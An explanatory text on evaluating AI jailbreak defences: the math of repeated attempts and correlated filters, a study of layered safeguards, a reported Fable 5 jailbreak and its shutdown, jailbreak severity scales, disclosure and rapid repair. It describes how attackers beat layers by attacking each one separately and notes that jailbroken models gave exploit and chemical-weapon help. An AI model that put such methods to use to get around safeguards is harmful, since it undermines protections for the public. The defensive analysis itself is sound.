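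The gain from a defence is the difference between how often attacks succeed without it and how often they succeed once attackers have adapted to it. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time without a defence, 2% of the time in the developer's own test, and 60% of the time once outsiders adapt their attacks. The defence has lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, rather than the 78 measured in the developer's test. That may still be useful, but it should be weighed against the harmless requests that the defence blocks.

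### Choosing between two partial defences

In an invented example, an image classifier with defence A keeps 60% accuracy under the attack used in its training and 5% under an attack left out of training. A classifier with defence B keeps 45% and 35% under the same two attacks. Defence A would rank higher in a paper that reported only the first attack.

If a share q of real attacks are of the kind used in training, the two defences' accuracy on attacked images, in per cent, is

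$$A = 60q+5(1-q), \qquad B = 45q+35(1-q)$$

A and B are equal at q = 2/3, where each keeps about 42%. A is better only if more than two-thirds of attackers use the attack the developer prepared for. Attackers have good reason to switch to the other attack, so B is usually the safer choice.

An attacker who can try both attacks on every image does better still. Union accuracy is at most 5% for A and at most 35% for B. B's could be much lower, since it would be 15.75% if the two attacks succeeded independently.

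On the strict view, both defences are broken. An attacker who uses the unseen attack and can choose among many images needs about 1.05 attempts on average to beat A and 1.54 to beat B. That difference hardly matters if failed attempts have no consequences. But if a website closes an account the first time it catches a forbidden image, B stops 35% of these attackers at their first attempt, compared with 5% for A.

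The comparison also depends on what the developer already uses. If the current defence keeps 45% on the seen attack and 20% on the unseen one, switching to A would gain 15 points on the seen attack and lose 15 on the unseen one. Switching to B would gain 15 points on the unseen attack and lose nothing on the seen one.

B might still be a bad choice if it made many more mistakes on clean images. Suppose A labels 95% of clean images correctly and B labels 80%, and that 100 out of 100,000 images have been altered with the unseen attack. B labels 30 more of the attacked images correctly than A does, but mislabels nearly 15,000 more of the clean ones. B is worth using only if a successful attack does at least about 500 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

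### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In Gray Swan's tests, attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time. With p = 0.014 and n = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 24%, so at least one succeeds about 76% of the time. The table shows how much a lower p would help.

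| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.7% | 7% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.14% | 1% | 13% | 34% |

Halving the success rate of each attempt does little to stop an attacker willing to try 300 times. Reducing it tenfold helps a lot more, although about a third of such attackers would still succeed.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose attacks succeed 70% of the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest. The average success rate is again 1.4%, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen request has only about a 2% chance of success. An attacker who will accept any forbidden answer can switch between requests, and will do much better than one who needs a particular answer.

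Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this dependence in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They ran the same automated attack several times on an undefended model, with different random choices each time. It succeeded on about 74% of 100 harmful requests. If the runs had been independent, at least one of two runs would have succeeded on 93% of the requests. But two runs mostly succeeded on the same requests. The average correlation between two runs' outcomes was 0.62, which implies a combined figure of about 81%.

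Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which raises p as they go on. The defender can respond too. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. With p at 1.4%, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{0.014}{0.014+0.986\times0.05}\approx 22\%$$

An attacker with one account would then have a 22% chance of succeeding instead of almost 100%. An attacker who could open unlimited accounts would need between four and five on average to succeed. The benefit of closing accounts therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new one, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

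At the same 50 cents an attempt and 1.4% success rate, one success costs about $36. That may deter someone who wants a forbidden joke, but not someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars. A success is also worth less if a search engine gives the same answer for free. Price estimates can also leave out a more effective attack. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models whose safeguards held, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

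### Layered safeguards

Companies often combine several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters miss a share p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second filter would still stop almost half of the attacks that the first lets through, but the pair would miss more than five times as many attacks as a developer who assumed independence would expect.

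The formula applies when both filters see the same input. Attacking each filter separately doesn't measure this correlation, because the prompt that gets past one may fail against the other. Nor does the formula cover an attacker who works on the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested these cases separately, using seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023:

- a filter for improbable text
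- a statistical check for odd-looking text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal signals
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and replies
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a step that runs several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote

Every attack was adapted to the safeguard it faced. The guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and the voting step reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference. One of those five, the filter for improbable text, had blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack that adds gibberish, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts used here.

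The next table shows the results when the researchers combined safeguards and attacked the combination directly. The prediction is the share of requests on which the separate attacks had beaten every safeguard in the group.

| Combination | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter and odd-text check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
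| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and refusal instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-text check and voting step | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

No pair did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together helped, but less than half as much as predicted. Adding the other six to the guard model made no difference that the test could detect.

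The predictions were probably too low mainly because attacks also fail by chance. A single run against the undefended model succeeds on 74% of requests, but by the formula above, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. A developer who compared two such runs could therefore conclude that a pair of useless filters had lowered the attack success rate by seven points. Three of the four predictions for pairs are within two points of that 67%.

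A high correlation between two filters can also be misleading. On 800 shared prompts, the improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison, which would make it easier to spot a filter that does nothing.

The safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests than expected. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the model alone refused 8%. Counting every prompt that at least one safeguard on its own caused the model to refuse gave a predicted refusal rate of 60% for all the safeguards together. The measured rate was 83%, including 23 prompts that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers it, so they can affect one another. On a separate set of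 harmless prompts, the full combination refused 398 of 400.

These numbers come from small, old models and shouldn't be read as estimates for a commercial product. Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. When another language model rewrote the prompts, using a thirtieth of the search budget, 19% of attacks got past the guard model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, attacks beat the six-safeguard combination on 6.3% of requests, compared with the predicted 1.3%. It therefore makes sense to attack the whole system, then remove one safeguard at a time and check whether attacks become easier. If they don't, that safeguard is only adding refusals and running costs.

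Layers also give less protection if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. If two filters each let through one random attempt in 100, independently of each other, an attacker who sees only a refusal would need about 10,000 attempts to get past both. If the system's responses show which filter blocked the attempt, and the attacker can work on each filter separately, about 200 attempts may be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that McKenzie and colleagues beat a set of safeguards in 2026 by breaking its stages in sequence. Developers should therefore avoid revealing which layer blocked a request.

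### Severity and the Claude Fable 5 episode

Counting successful attacks gives a trivial answer the same weight as a dangerous one. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak led to a leading model being taken offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". Someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after the launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company denied that it was a real jailbreak.

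A different report led to the shutdown. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government issued an export-control order on 12 June. Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, reported the next day that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

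Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later said that several less capable models could also find them, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

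The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, both said access would return on 1 July, and Anthropic confirmed that day that it had restored access. By then it had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests in routine programming.

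Almost all the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a strong reason to call it minor. Still, the comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, and other researchers can repeat it. If the comparison holds up, the jailbreak showed a gap in the safeguards but gave attackers very little they didn't already have.

Anthropic says it designed the safeguards with such gaps in mind. It set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin makes small jailbreaks less severe, but it also causes more harmless requests to be refused.

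After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and the total of four scores sets the level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
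- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1, and a simple count of jailbreaks would be a very poor measure of a model's safety.

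Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is correct.

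Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for a single jailbreak, but it could hide a growing danger. If several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can say that its rivals' models give the same help. Each new jailbreak then adds little to what attackers can already do, even though they have far more help than they had a year before. Reviewers could reduce this problem by also comparing each jailbreak with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date.

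Who assigns the rating also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the Anthropic proposal, point out that developers generally grade jailbreaks of their own models by unpublished rules and have a reason to understate their severity. They want companies to publish these rules now and an independent organisation to take over grading later. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so he has seen disputes over grading first-hand but also has a professional interest in outside testing.

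In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, and compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Common definitions would make companies' ratings easier to compare but wouldn't ensure that the graders are independent.

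### Repairing a defence after a break

A weakness does less harm if the defender can fix it quickly. Dai, Xiang and colleagues call this ability resilience and define it with a clock. At time t′ an attacker introduces a new kind of attack, which enlarges the set of known attacks from K_old to K_new. Writing L_t(K) for the model's error at time t under the attacks in K, a resilient defence must satisfy

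$$L_{t'}(K_{\text{old}})\le\delta_k,\qquad L_{t'}(K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_u,\qquad L_{t'+\Delta t}(K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_k$$

The defence must keep the error rate on old attacks below a limit δ_k, keep the error rate on the new attack below a limit δ_u, and recover within a time Δt. The limit δ_u is at least as high as δ_k because more errors are tolerable at first. Error on clean inputs must also stay below a limit throughout.

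Suppose a developer tolerates up to 60% error on known attacks and 70% when a new one appears, and allows a week for recovery. Of the two invented classifiers, A fails as soon as the unseen attack appears, because its error under that attack is 95%. B's error is 65%, so it could pass if few other images are misclassified only under the older attack. A developer therefore can't meet the definition through repairs alone, because the classifier also needs some robustness to unseen attacks.

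Time is counted from the first use of the attack, not from when the defender notices it. This makes the condition hard to meet, because a discreet attacker may go undetected for months. Dai, Xiang and colleagues also assume that the defender sees only the altered inputs and has to work out the rest. They suggest starting with an easier version, in which the defender is told what kinds of change the new attack allows.

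Peng and colleagues tested fast repairs for language models in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each jailbreak strategy, used a language model to generate many similar ones, and trained an input filter on the results. The best version cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on new variants. If 60% of attempts had succeeded before, these factors would leave 0.25% and 4%. This is strong evidence that one example can be enough to block a family of attacks. It is weaker evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who studies it and designs something new. The defender also still has to obtain the first example.

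How much repair helps depends on how long each weakness stays open. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak every 30 days. If the company takes three days to notice and fix each one, a working jailbreak is available 10% of the time, and if it takes 15 days, 50% of the time. For a fraud filter, the faster repair could prevent most of the losses. But if a jailbreak exposes instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, three days may be far too long.

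Slow reporting adds to the delay. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given steps for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave argue that outsiders often have no safe way to report such findings, and that existing programmes usually impose broad secrecy agreements. They propose a clearing house like the one that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would tell every affected company at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and publish how long each company took.

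Repairs can also make a model less useful. If each new filter blocked another 0.1% of harmless requests, with no overlap, twenty filters would block 2% of them. After each repair, the developer should repeat the tests on harmless requests as well as the old attacks. A developer who has released a model's parameters can't rely on repairs, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can keep using the unrepaired version.
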